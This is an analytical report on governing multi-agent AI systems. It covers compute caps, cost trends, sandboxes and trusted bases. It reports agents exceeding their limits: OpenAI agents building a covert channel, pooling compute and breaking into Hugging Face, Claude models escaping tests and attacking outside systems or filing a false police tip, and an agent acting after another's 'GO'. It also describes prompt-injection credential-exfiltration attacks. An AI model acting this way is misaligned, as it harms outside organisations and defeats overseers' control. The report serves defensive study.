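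Agents can also combine their budgets by passing a task from one to the next. In the same tests, which had budgets of up to 30 million tokens, the software replaced the earlier part of a model's working record with a summary whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens, and the model carried on. A new agent starting from another agent's notes is in much the same position as a model continuing from a summary. A cap on each run might therefore fail to stop a long task if agents can leave notes for their successors.

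### The argument for a compute limit

Let *P* be the number of tokens that the permitted job needs, and *U* the smallest number with which the agents could do something unwanted. A cap of *B* tokens allows the first and prevents the second if

*P* ≤ *B* < *U*.

For such a cap to exist and to hold, four things have to be true:

- More compute gives agents more ability, so taking compute away reduces it.
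- The enforcer counts all the compute the agents use.
- The agents have no uncounted substitute.
- The unwanted task needs more compute than the permitted one.

### More tokens, longer tasks

The best evidence that compute increases ability comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested models with a wide range of token budgets. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that models solved about 8 percent of its narrow cybersecurity tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens. On software engineering tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25 percent.

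AISI also estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes 80 percent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. For the best models on cybersecurity tasks, the horizon rose from about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens to about 14 hours with 50 million, so twenty times as many tokens made the horizon about seven times as long. If the relationship between those two points is a power law, halving the budget shortens the horizon by a little over a third. Caps therefore reduce ability in this setting, but less than proportionally.

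Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates two cases in which a model uses more compute. The model may be doing a larger task, or it may be using more compute on a task of the same size. A compute cap can make the larger task impossible. When the extra compute goes to repeated attempts at the same task, a cap only lowers the chance of success, because an early attempt may work.

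More compute doesn't help with everything. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. Checking was easy in the cybersecurity tests because the models received a signal showing whether they had succeeded. The contract checker gets no such signal when it misreads a clause. Ye and Tan's puzzle experiment, in which success rose with more generous contracts, is weaker evidence because a short deadline may explain the difference.

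### Agents that leave their budget unused

An agent has to use a larger budget to benefit from it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling*, gave Gemini 2.5 Pro hard questions to answer by searching the web, and capped the number of times it could use each tool:

| Budget per tool | Told what remained? | Searches made | Correct answers | Cost per question |
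|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 7.87 | 10.3% | 5.2 cents |
| 30 | No | 13.77 | 10.5% | 8.0 cents |
| 100 | No | 14.24 | 12.6% | 9.9 cents |
| 10 | Yes | 8.48 | 12.8% | 6.8 cents |

Raising the budget from 30 to 100 hardly changed the number of searches. The agent usually stopped because it thought it had an answer or was stuck. Accuracy rose by two points, but with so few extra searches, chance could account for much of that.

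An agent with a running count of its remaining budget in its record did as well with a budget of 10 as an agent without the count did with 100. With the count and a budget of 100, accuracy reached 14.6 percent. The model is now old and the differences are small, though accuracy also rose with two other models and on two other sets of questions.

This result is a problem for anyone who wants to use a cap to limit an agent's ability. A cap of 100 had almost the same effect as a cap of 30, because the agent rarely reached it. A short addition to the agent's record also let it achieve more within a budget of 10. A company that measures what its agents can do under a given cap may therefore have to measure again after changing a prompt.

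### Agents' forecasts of their own use

Agents would be easier to govern if they could report in advance how much compute a job will take. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether five models could do this on four kinds of task: solving a box-pushing puzzle, answering questions that require searching, fixing software bugs, and managing a simulated warehouse. They recorded each run, then replayed it to the same model, stopping after every step to ask how much more the job would need. The model could give a range or declare the job impossible.

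In all 20 combinations of model and task, the models underestimated what they still needed more often than they overestimated it. Their ranges contained the true figure about half the time at best, and in one combination they never did. Success at the tasks was only weakly related to skill at forecasting. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 answered the most search questions correctly, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave better ranges.

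The models were also slow to recognise failure. In runs that eventually failed, they still judged success possible more than 70 percent of the time after using 60 percent of the budget. Their forecasts dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run. The purchasing company therefore can't rely on the price researcher to give up in time, and a meter outside the agent has to track how much of the budget it has used.

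The forecasts are still somewhat useful. If software stopped each run as soon as the model rated it impossible, it would save 28 to 64 percent of the tokens spent on failed runs, depending on the model, but lower the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. These figures come from replayed runs, and forecasting after every step would also use tokens.

Caps may also work partly because agents forecast poorly. An agent that keeps using compute on a hopeless approach has less left for a good one. Agents' forecasting could improve quickly, however. With fine-tuning, Lin and colleagues raised a small model's accuracy at judging whether it could finish a puzzle from 25.5 percent to about 90 percent, although precise estimates remained difficult. An agent that abandoned dead ends early could do more under the same cap.

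### Work that the meter doesn't see

The company's meter misses help from people as well as from outside agents. Tomašev and colleagues point out that people can supply what a group of agents lacks, for instance by doing specialised or physical work for it.

The agents might also run a model of their own. *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, from the AI research group Epoch AI, reports that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. If the purchasing agents could install one on a company computer, they would have a weaker assistant whose tokens nobody counted. A compute cap therefore depends on the company also restricting the agents' actions, by controlling what they can download, which programs they can start and which websites they can reach.

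Choosing among models more carefully can also replace some compute. *The Capability Frontier* estimates that 21 models used together on 16 benchmarks could make 54 percent fewer errors than the best single model on each, at the same cost, or match that model's accuracy for 85 percent less money. These figures are closer to a ceiling than a forecast, since a working system would presumably need a reliable way to pick the right model for each question. But a dollar cap based on tests of the best single model could be almost seven times too high for a team that chose that well.

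### Long tasks and harmful tasks

Across the cybersecurity and software tasks AISI examined, the compute an agent needs rises with the time a skilled person would take. Roughly, a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week's work takes billions. The relationship varies a good deal from task to task, and AISI hasn't tested it in other fields.

In some cases this makes a cap quite effective. One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, is a simulated attack on a computer network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. None of the models tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. The purchasing team's allowance of 100,000 is 300 times smaller, so the company can easily set a cap that permits buying chairs and rules out such an attack. The company also has to prevent the agents from carrying work over from job to job, because 300 jobs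 together have 30 million tokens.

A software company may be unable to set a token cap that stops attacks without also stopping its own work. If its agents need 30 million tokens to rebuild a large program, any cap that allows this also allows an attack that needs the same amount. The company can instead try to tell the two apart by the tools and files they require.

A cap also excludes the longest tasks first, whether or not they are harmful. Some harmful actions, such as a wrong payment or a leaked price, take little compute. For these, *U* is far smaller than *P*, so any cap low enough to prevent them would also prevent the purchase.

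### A dollar cap after a year

Even a well-chosen cap goes out of date if the unwanted task becomes cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, put the fall in the price of reaching a given benchmark score at 13-fold a year. The amount of such work that a fixed sum buys therefore doubles every

12 × ln 2 / ln 13 ≈ 3.2 months.

After a year, a $10 cap allows work that would have cost $130 when the company set the cap, and after two years, $1,690. A task that costs $1,000 today would fit within the cap in about 21 months.

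The full analysis, which Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, bases on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games, produces different rates for different kinds of work. These are the doubling times they imply:

| Kind of work | Price fall per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Performance that models have only just reached | 75-fold | 1.9 months |
| Mathematics | 16- to 19-fold | 2.8 to 3.0 months |
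| All five benchmarks | 13-fold | 3.2 months |
| Puzzles based on games | 7- to 10-fold | 3.6 to 4.3 months |
| Performance that models reached two years ago | 4.7-fold | 5.4 months |

The permitted job also becomes cheaper, so the company could lower the cap by 47 percent every quarter to keep pace. That works only if the prices of the permitted job and the dangerous task fall at the same rate. Buying chairs is routine, but a dangerous task may be at the edge of what models can do, where prices fall fastest. At the rates in the table, the gap between the price of a new ability and that of an old one would narrow 16-fold in a year, so a cap set with a comfortable margin could lose most of that margin before the annual review.

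These rates are uncertain. Roodman and Bye warn against reading their figures as exact, because benchmarks are an imperfect guide to the cost of real work. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about 3-fold a year on one mathematics contest to as much as 1,000-fold a year for some levels of performance. At 3-fold, a fixed sum would buy twice as much after about seven and a half months, so the company would still need to revise its cap, though less often.

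### Whether a token cap ages too

Changes in token prices do not affect a cap set in tokens, but the cap becomes less restrictive if newer models can do more with each token.

In AISI's earlier results, a tight token cap slowed the growth in models' ability on cybersecurity tasks but didn't stop it. With the budget fixed at 2.5 million tokens per task, the time horizon of the best models on these tasks doubled every 4.7 months from late 2024. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million.

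In one comparison, a token cap would have loosened faster than a dollar cap as models improved. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27 percent on a set of difficult mathematics problems in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million in December. Token use fell almost ninefold in eight months, but the cost fell only about threefold because each GPT-5.2 token was more expensive. The comparison covers only one pair of models, at different reasoning settings, so it doesn't establish a general rate. It still shows why tokens are a poor unit of compute when the model changes, since a token from a larger model can take much more computation to produce.

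A company can slow the ageing of its token caps by tying each one to a named model and testing the agents again before switching models. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the test. With the model fixed, most of the remaining change would come from better tools, better prompts and shared code.

Limiting an AI's cost relative to a person's doesn't solve the problem either. Redwood Research estimated how quickly the length of tasks AIs can complete is growing, counting only work below a maximum ratio of AI cost to human cost. That length doubled about every three months even at the strictest ratios. Redwood cautions that AIs may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of any given length, which would make the work look cheaper than it is.

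### Networks of lesser agents

All of these estimates come from testing one model at a time. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear as a network of agents. They call this the "patchwork AGI" hypothesis. No single agent would be able to do all of these tasks, but the agents would cover one another's gaps by delegating work, sharing tools and buying skills.

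The argument is mainly economic. The strongest model is too expensive for most jobs, so companies build many cheaper, specialised agents, and common communication standards make those agents easy to combine. General ability could then build up gradually, or arrive suddenly when someone introduces a better orchestrator. People might not notice, because tests of the individual agents would give the same results as before.

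The case has weakened in one respect since December 2025. Tomašev and colleagues supported it partly by observing that most models could then complete software tasks only if they took less than three hours. AISI's estimate of 14 hours is based on different tasks and a different success rate, but a single model can evidently now do more of the work that might have needed a network.

Some replies accept the hypothesis and develop it. *Role differentiation as ignition of a collective information engine* (2026) uses a mathematical model in which a population of agents can shift abruptly into a highly coordinated state. Better routing or clearer messages can cause this shift without any change in the agents, but agents below a certain capacity never shift, however good the orchestration. If real networks behave this way, a group could gain abilities without using more compute, and a compute cap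 that used to work might stop working.

Experiments offer less support so far. In Kim and colleagues' scaling study, teams did no better on average than a single agent with the same token budget. The pooled models in *The Capability Frontier* did much better than any one of them, but on separate benchmarks. No one has shown a network reaching general ability that its members lack. The OpenAI agents that built their own message channel show that agents can organise themselves without permission. That is worrying, but it doesn't show how much more a network can do than its members.

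Methods for detecting such a network are also mostly proposals. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, and for clusters of agents that keep working closely together. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes adding this kind of detection to a system for governing agent economies. One possible definition comes from Jørgensen and Weichwald's *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026), which treats a group as a single agent if a simple model of one agent faithfully describes what the group does. They use this definition to measure how far different voting systems make a group behave like one agent. Applying the definition to thousands of language-model agents would be much harder.

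### Markets with walls

Tomašev and colleagues propose confining agents' dealings to a bounded market instead of capping each agent. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) had already classified agent markets by whether people build them deliberately or they emerge on their own, and by how easily their effects pass into the human economy. In a market that emerges on its own and has no boundary, agents take part in ordinary commerce, which the paper treats as the default outcome.

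The proposed market would contain smaller markets, with monitored gateways between them. An agent that runs code, for example, couldn't directly call one that holds data. Agents, including those that other agents created, would have identities tied to legal owners. A small charge on each interaction would discourage floods of messages.

The market that Tomašev and colleagues propose would quarantine a group of agents and impose strict quotas on it if the group took an unusual share of the computing power, started new agents rapidly or suddenly became much better at test problems. This would address pooling and copying better than a fixed cap on each agent, because monitoring would cover the whole group. Tomašev and colleagues expect capable agents to learn to stay just below any known threshold, so the thresholds would be secret and would change.

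*Distributional AGI Safety* reports no test of these measures and recommends starting with prototypes for narrow uses. *Institutional AI* (2026) also argues that safety has to cover the whole system, since even perfectly aligned agents can fail because of how people organise them. But whoever runs the market would hold a lot of power, and Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a company, or the agents themselves, might capture it.

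They also describe a "leakage problem". Agents are useful because they affect the outside world, but every channel they use to do so is a possible way out. People could approve each consequential action, but a large network might produce more requests than they could read. Sealing the market completely would avoid this, but the purchasing team could then only simulate buying chairs.

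## Where the boundary has to be drawn

Agents need openings in their boundary to do useful work, and each opening needs a guard. The guards and everything they depend on make up the trusted base, the parts that must all work for the boundary to hold. "Trusted" here means that the company relies on these parts, whether or not they are trustworthy. A fault in any of them can undo careful rules and budgets elsewhere.

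### What the purchasing team relies on

The purchasing team's trusted base extends well beyond the gateway:

| Part | What it has to do | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway and its rules | Check every model call and tool call | An agent edits a rule |
| Credentials | Let only the gateway log in to the bank | Someone leaves a password in a shared file |
| Network rules | Block every way out except the gateway | A permitted website can do more than anyone checked |
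| Meter | Count tokens for the whole job | A restart resets the balance |
| Logs | Record each agent's actions where agents can't edit them | Nobody can tell which agent caused a payment |
| Reference records | Supply the facts that rules check | An agent can write to the accounting ledger |
| Outside programs | Act on agents' output only after a check | A program treats an agent's entry as an approval |
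| People on call | Stop a run when an alarm is real | Nobody knows who has the authority |

Outside programs are easy to forget because they aren't part of the agent system. Suppose the accounts department has a program that pays every invoice marked "approved" in the supplier database each night. The contract checker could then cause a payment without the buyer by marking an invoice "approved", and only a routine database edit would pass through the gateway. The agents would in effect have a second payment tool with no rules on it, unless the company sent the program's payments through the gateway or stopped agents from changing that field.

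A smaller trusted base is easier to test, which is why the reference monitor had to be small. The company can shrink the base by removing things that need protection. For example, if the agents never hold the bank password, it can't leak through their files and messages.

### Anthropic's three boundaries

Anthropic draws the boundary differently for three products, partly based on how well the user can supervise the agent. On claude.ai, code that Claude writes runs in a temporary container on Anthropic's servers, with no access to the user's own files. Claude Code works on a developer's computer. Its sandbox lets it read files and write inside the project folder, but blocks the network by default. Permission requests fell by 84 percent with this sandbox.

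Claude Cowork is for office workers, and Anthropic doesn't expect them to judge whether a command is safe. The code therefore runs in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, which can access only the folders the user chose and a settings folder. The user's passwords stay outside the virtual machine.

Anthropic recommends limiting the environment first and steering the model second, because checks by a model always miss something. In an optional mode of Claude Code, a model decides which commands can run without the user's approval. That model blocks only about 0.4 percent of harmless commands, but misses about 17 percent of actions that go beyond what the user wanted.

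An internal exercise showed how checks on the model can all fail for the same reason. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that included sending the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude complied in 24 of 25 attempts. The checks failed because they look for actions the user didn't intend, and here the user had supplied the instructions. Limits on which files Claude can read and where it can send data would have blocked the transfer regardless of who gave the instructions.

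Limits on the environment can fail too. Cowork has to reach Anthropic's own servers, so its network rules allowed that address. An outside researcher showed that a malicious file could get Claude to upload a user's files to someone else's Anthropic account. The sandbox worked as designed, because the upload went to a permitted address. Anthropic now lets a request through only if it carries the credentials of the user's own session. It also now treats permission to reach an address as permission to use every function there.

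In Anthropic's experience, widely used components such as virtual machines held up, and the failures were in parts it had built itself, including the filter on network addresses. A company designing its own gateway should probably expect the same.

Isolation also has drawbacks. Security software on a customer's computers can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, so administrators have to export its logs afterwards instead of watching events live. Strengthening one part of the trusted base can therefore weaken another. Cowork also became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the agent's loop outside it and left only code execution inside. Anthropic judged the loss of security to be minimal because the virtual machine still restricts the code the agent runs.

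Teams of agents add a problem of trust. A sub-agent can read an untrusted web page and pass on only a few structured facts, which protects the main agent from the rest of the page. But if the main agent trusts the sub-agent's report more than it would trust the page, it is more likely to accept false statements that the report repeats from the page.

### Microsoft's four failures

Microsoft reached similar conclusions after a year of running its Azure SRE Agent, which investigates and fixes problems in cloud systems. Its 2026 account describes four failures, none involving an attacker, that led to a redesign.

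| What the agent did | Microsoft's response | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Got itself a new login after the old one expired, and saved it | The agent's code runs in a separate virtual machine that never receives a real credential | In place |
| Sent a test image to a public website to have the text read | A boundary outside the agent's control blocks outgoing connections by default | In place |
| Found a customer's password and saved it to memory, with a note not to use it | Software removes secrets from tool results before the model reads them | Internal pilot |
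| Shut down a machine after completing three of five safety checks | A separate guard weighs the action, its target and the evidence for it | Under construction |

In the old design, the program that controlled the agent ran on the same machine as the code the agent wrote. The agent could read the program and copy its method of obtaining logins. Microsoft could have added more checks to that program, but the agent could have inspected or disabled those too.

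In the new design, the agent's tools receive a placeholder instead of a password. When a request leaves the virtual machine, software outside the machine swaps the placeholder for a real credential, but only if the request is the one Microsoft's system approved. Each placeholder works once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation. If the purchasing company used this design, the buyer could use a placeholder to pay only one supplier, and an agent that copied it into the database would gain nothing.

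This protects the credential, but the buyer could still pay the right supplier the wrong amount. In Microsoft's fourth failure, the agent likewise had permission to shut down machines but did so at the wrong moment. For now, the agent can read freely, a person must approve every change, and the system blocks deletions. The planned guard would allow low-risk changes and stop any change whose evidence is missing or out of date. Microsoft calls this the least settled part of the design.

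Several people with different access rights may share one agent, so the software also uses the caller's role to determine which tools, memory and credentials are available before the agent starts work. Otherwise, a junior employee could use the agent's authority to do things their own role doesn't permit, or leave an instruction in shared memory that takes effect when an administrator later uses the agent.

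Microsoft is still finding gaps. An action it had blocked in one tool remained possible by another route, and a connected tool could start doing more after Microsoft had approved it. The company therefore has to recheck its trusted base whenever a tool changes. Microsoft's account gives no failure rates, so it is better evidence of what can go wrong than of how well the new layers work.

### Layers that fail together

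Both companies use several layers so that one can stop what another misses. As with two reviewers who read the same record, a second layer helps less if both can fail for the same reason. Let *p* be the chance that either layer fails, and *c* the chance of a shared cause that defeats both. If their other failures are independent, the chance that both fail is

*c* + (*p* − *c*)² / (1 − *c*).

If each layer fails once in 100 attempts and the failures share no cause, both layers fail together once in 10,000 attempts. But if half of each layer's failures come from a shared cause, *c* is 0.005 and both fail together about once in 200. The second layer then halves the risk instead of reducing it a hundredfold.

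Two layers can fail from the same cause if they rely on the same service, administrator or model. Using a different model for each layer may help less than hoped. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a comparison of more than 350 models in which two models gave the same answer about 60 percent of the time when both were wrong.

The formula is also too optimistic about agents that look for a way through, because they can try many times. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes an Anthropic test in a deliberately weakened sandbox. The test had more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Claude Mythos 5 used files or credentials outside the sandbox in 39 percent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 percent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 percent.

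That is a large improvement, but the remaining risk grows with the number of agents. If 100 agents each faced such a scenario with an independent 3.1 percent chance of going outside, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.969<sup>100</sup>, or about 96 percent. Ordinary work should offer far fewer temptations than this test. However, Mythos 5.2 also suspected more often than most earlier Claude models that it was in a test, so its behaviour there may be a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere.

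Teams are already much larger than 100 agents. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 agents worked for eight days on a prototype operating system. Separate sandboxes, like those of the team that formalised Fermat's Last Theorem, limit what an agent can reach if it escapes. But any files or databases the agents share belong in the trusted base, because one agent's discovery can spread through them to all the others.

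### How OpenAI's agents joined up

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents at the company that were meant to be isolated built their own message channel in a shared internal service, which they also used to reach the internet. The service was supposed to keep agents apart from one another and from the internet, so both failures had a shared cause.

The agents also pooled the computing power of separate runs, so a cap on each run could not have capped the group. A tighter cap might still have helped, because agents that reasoned for longer were more likely to join the message channel, and OpenAI gave some agents far more reasoning tokens than its products allow.

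The channel also undermined the agents' own restraint. One agent hesitated because an action seemed unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent posted the word "GO". Others refused to take part, but they couldn't stop the rest. Approvals therefore need to come through a channel that agents can't write to.

The first message dates from 12 May. OpenAI's technical report describes three occasions when staff could have stopped the activity sooner. An internal team noticed some of it in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders linked it to the message channel, but the staff on call advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop. After an outage in early July, OpenAI closed the routes it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. The agents rebuilt the channel the next day and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI began to stop the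 runs only after another alert on 19 July.

People had seen the signs but didn't recognise what they meant, so better logs alone would not have been enough. OpenAI has set clearer rules about who must respond and who can stop a run. Staff are expected to pause the work after a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is false. OpenAI also removed the shared service from the affected environment, moved high-risk code into virtual machines and added two independent layers of network control. It now requires software to monitor the reasoning of its stronger models whenever they use tools in training or evaluations.

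OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But it refined its monitors using lessons from the incident, so they may be slower to catch a different kind of failure. OpenAI also found that soft limits, in this case the instructions and software from its public products, could make agents over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. Still, a few agents out of a thousand might try, and one can open a route for the others.

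### Anthropic's incidents

None of the reports on Anthropic's incidents describes agents working together, so the incidents bear on boundaries in general. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traces the unintended internet connection in the three cases of unauthorised access to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. Anthropic dates the earliest case to April. It began reviewing its records on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day.

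Anthropic later found a fourth case, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked an outside organisation's machine that it believed was part of the exercise. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* (2026) reports that the model had accidentally made its task impossible and tried eight times to leave it, but had no way to do so. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) points out that all four cases occurred in evaluations built by the same partner. That partner's network settings were part of Anthropic's trusted base, and one kind of mistake in them was enough to expose several models.

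Anthropic has since added a classifier that checks for escape attempts and unexpected internet access during tests. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also searched its recent evaluations for escapes and found no case in which a model had broken out of Anthropic's own sandbox software to reach outside resources. It found configuration mistakes that models had used, but none led to a compromise of outside systems.

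In October, Anthropic reported a less serious group of incidents, in which Claude models took unintended actions on other organisations' websites, including some run by government agencies. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. Its instructions prohibited creating accounts or submitting anything destructive, but didn't rule out submitting forms, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* (2026). A gateway that refused every outgoing form by default would have blocked the tip. Anthropic responded by restricting some kinds of internet access during testing, according to Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* (2026).

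All of these failures went on for a long time before anyone acted on them:

| Incident | First event | Found or acted on | Delay | Agents working together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's message channel and break-ins | 12 May | 19 July | 68 days | Yes |
| Anthropic's first three cases | April | 23 July | 12 to 16 weeks | No |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | Disclosed in September | About eight months | No |
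| False tip to the police | 18 July | Late September | About ten weeks | No |

The delays aren't strictly comparable, because the first starts with a message between agents, long before any outside system was harmed. OpenAI's delay was eight days when counted from the start of the break-in at Hugging Face. The purchasing team could make many wrong payments in that time.

Impossible tasks also make agents more likely to try to cross a boundary. The evaluation behind the Hugging Face incident included 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 tasks were 22 percent of the total but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message channel. In the January case, the Claude model carried on only after it had tried to quit and failed. Companies can reduce this risk by giving agents a way to report that a task is impossible and stop. OpenAI now trains its models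 to do so.

### When nobody owns the whole network

So far, one company has controlled all the agents, even if it relied on a partner or supplier for part of the boundary. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute wrote for the Australian government in August 2026, also covers agents from different organisations. It sorts systems into three tiers by the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common:

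| | One organisation | Shared framework | Open environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing example | The four agents buy from a price list | The buyer joins a marketplace with rules for all members | The price researcher contacts unknown agents online |
| Basis for trust | All the agents come from the same company | The framework vouches for members | Only what an agent can verify |
| Who can enforce limits | The company, on every agent | Each member on its own agents, and the framework on its members | Each company on its own agents |
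| Added risks | Errors and behaviour that arise between agents | Members with conflicting incentives | Unknown identities and effects across a whole population of agents |

Risks from one tier carry over to the next. Several risks within a single company concern control more than accuracy. An agent that serves two clients may reveal one client's data to the other. Sub-agents may keep running after someone shuts down the agent that started them. After a bad payment, the company may be unable to tell which agent caused it or who was responsible for that agent.

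The institute also describes errors that persist in a group's shared records. In AI Village, a public experiment in which agents running on different companies' models work together, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Another agent then created an empty file with a matching name, and the others took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for it for four days, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real. Using models from different companies didn't prevent the error.

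Within one company, managers can order every remedy themselves. They can give each running agent its own identity, link it to a named person, keep one log of the whole chain of work and mark which shared files someone has verified. The institute particularly recommends that agents hand over work in forms with fixed fields, because the recipient is more likely to ask about an empty field than about a vague sentence, whose meaning it might guess. If the "approved by" field on the orchestrator's form is empty, the gateway can hold the order.

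A marketplace could require similar identities and logs from its members and expel those that broke the rules, but it would still depend on each member to control its own agents. An open environment has no central authority to set or enforce such rules. The institute's default there is for a company to distrust other agents and to contain and verify every interaction. The company can narrow what its own agents may do, or join others in adopting voluntary standards, but it can't make an unknown agent follow those standards.

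A company can also move to a less protected tier without noticing. If a supplier replaces its sales clerk with an agent, the company's purchasing team becomes part of a larger system that the company doesn't govern, even though the company changed nothing.

The framework is a way to work out who can act, and each organisation chooses its own controls. The outer tiers mostly concern future systems, because the companies the institute consulted rarely connected agents on purpose, even across their own departments. The exception was coding agents that start their own helpers.

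The Hugging Face incident is an early example of a failure that crossed organisations. Hugging Face could replace stolen credentials and repair its systems, but only OpenAI could stop the agents. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without naming OpenAI's agents as the source. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer, but the companies didn't connect their investigations until 20 July, when they found they were looking at the same credentials. In October, after Anthropic's report, US officials said they now required AI companies to notify anyone affected by such incidents. Notification would help a victim respond sooner, but the victim would still depend on the company running the agents to shut them down.
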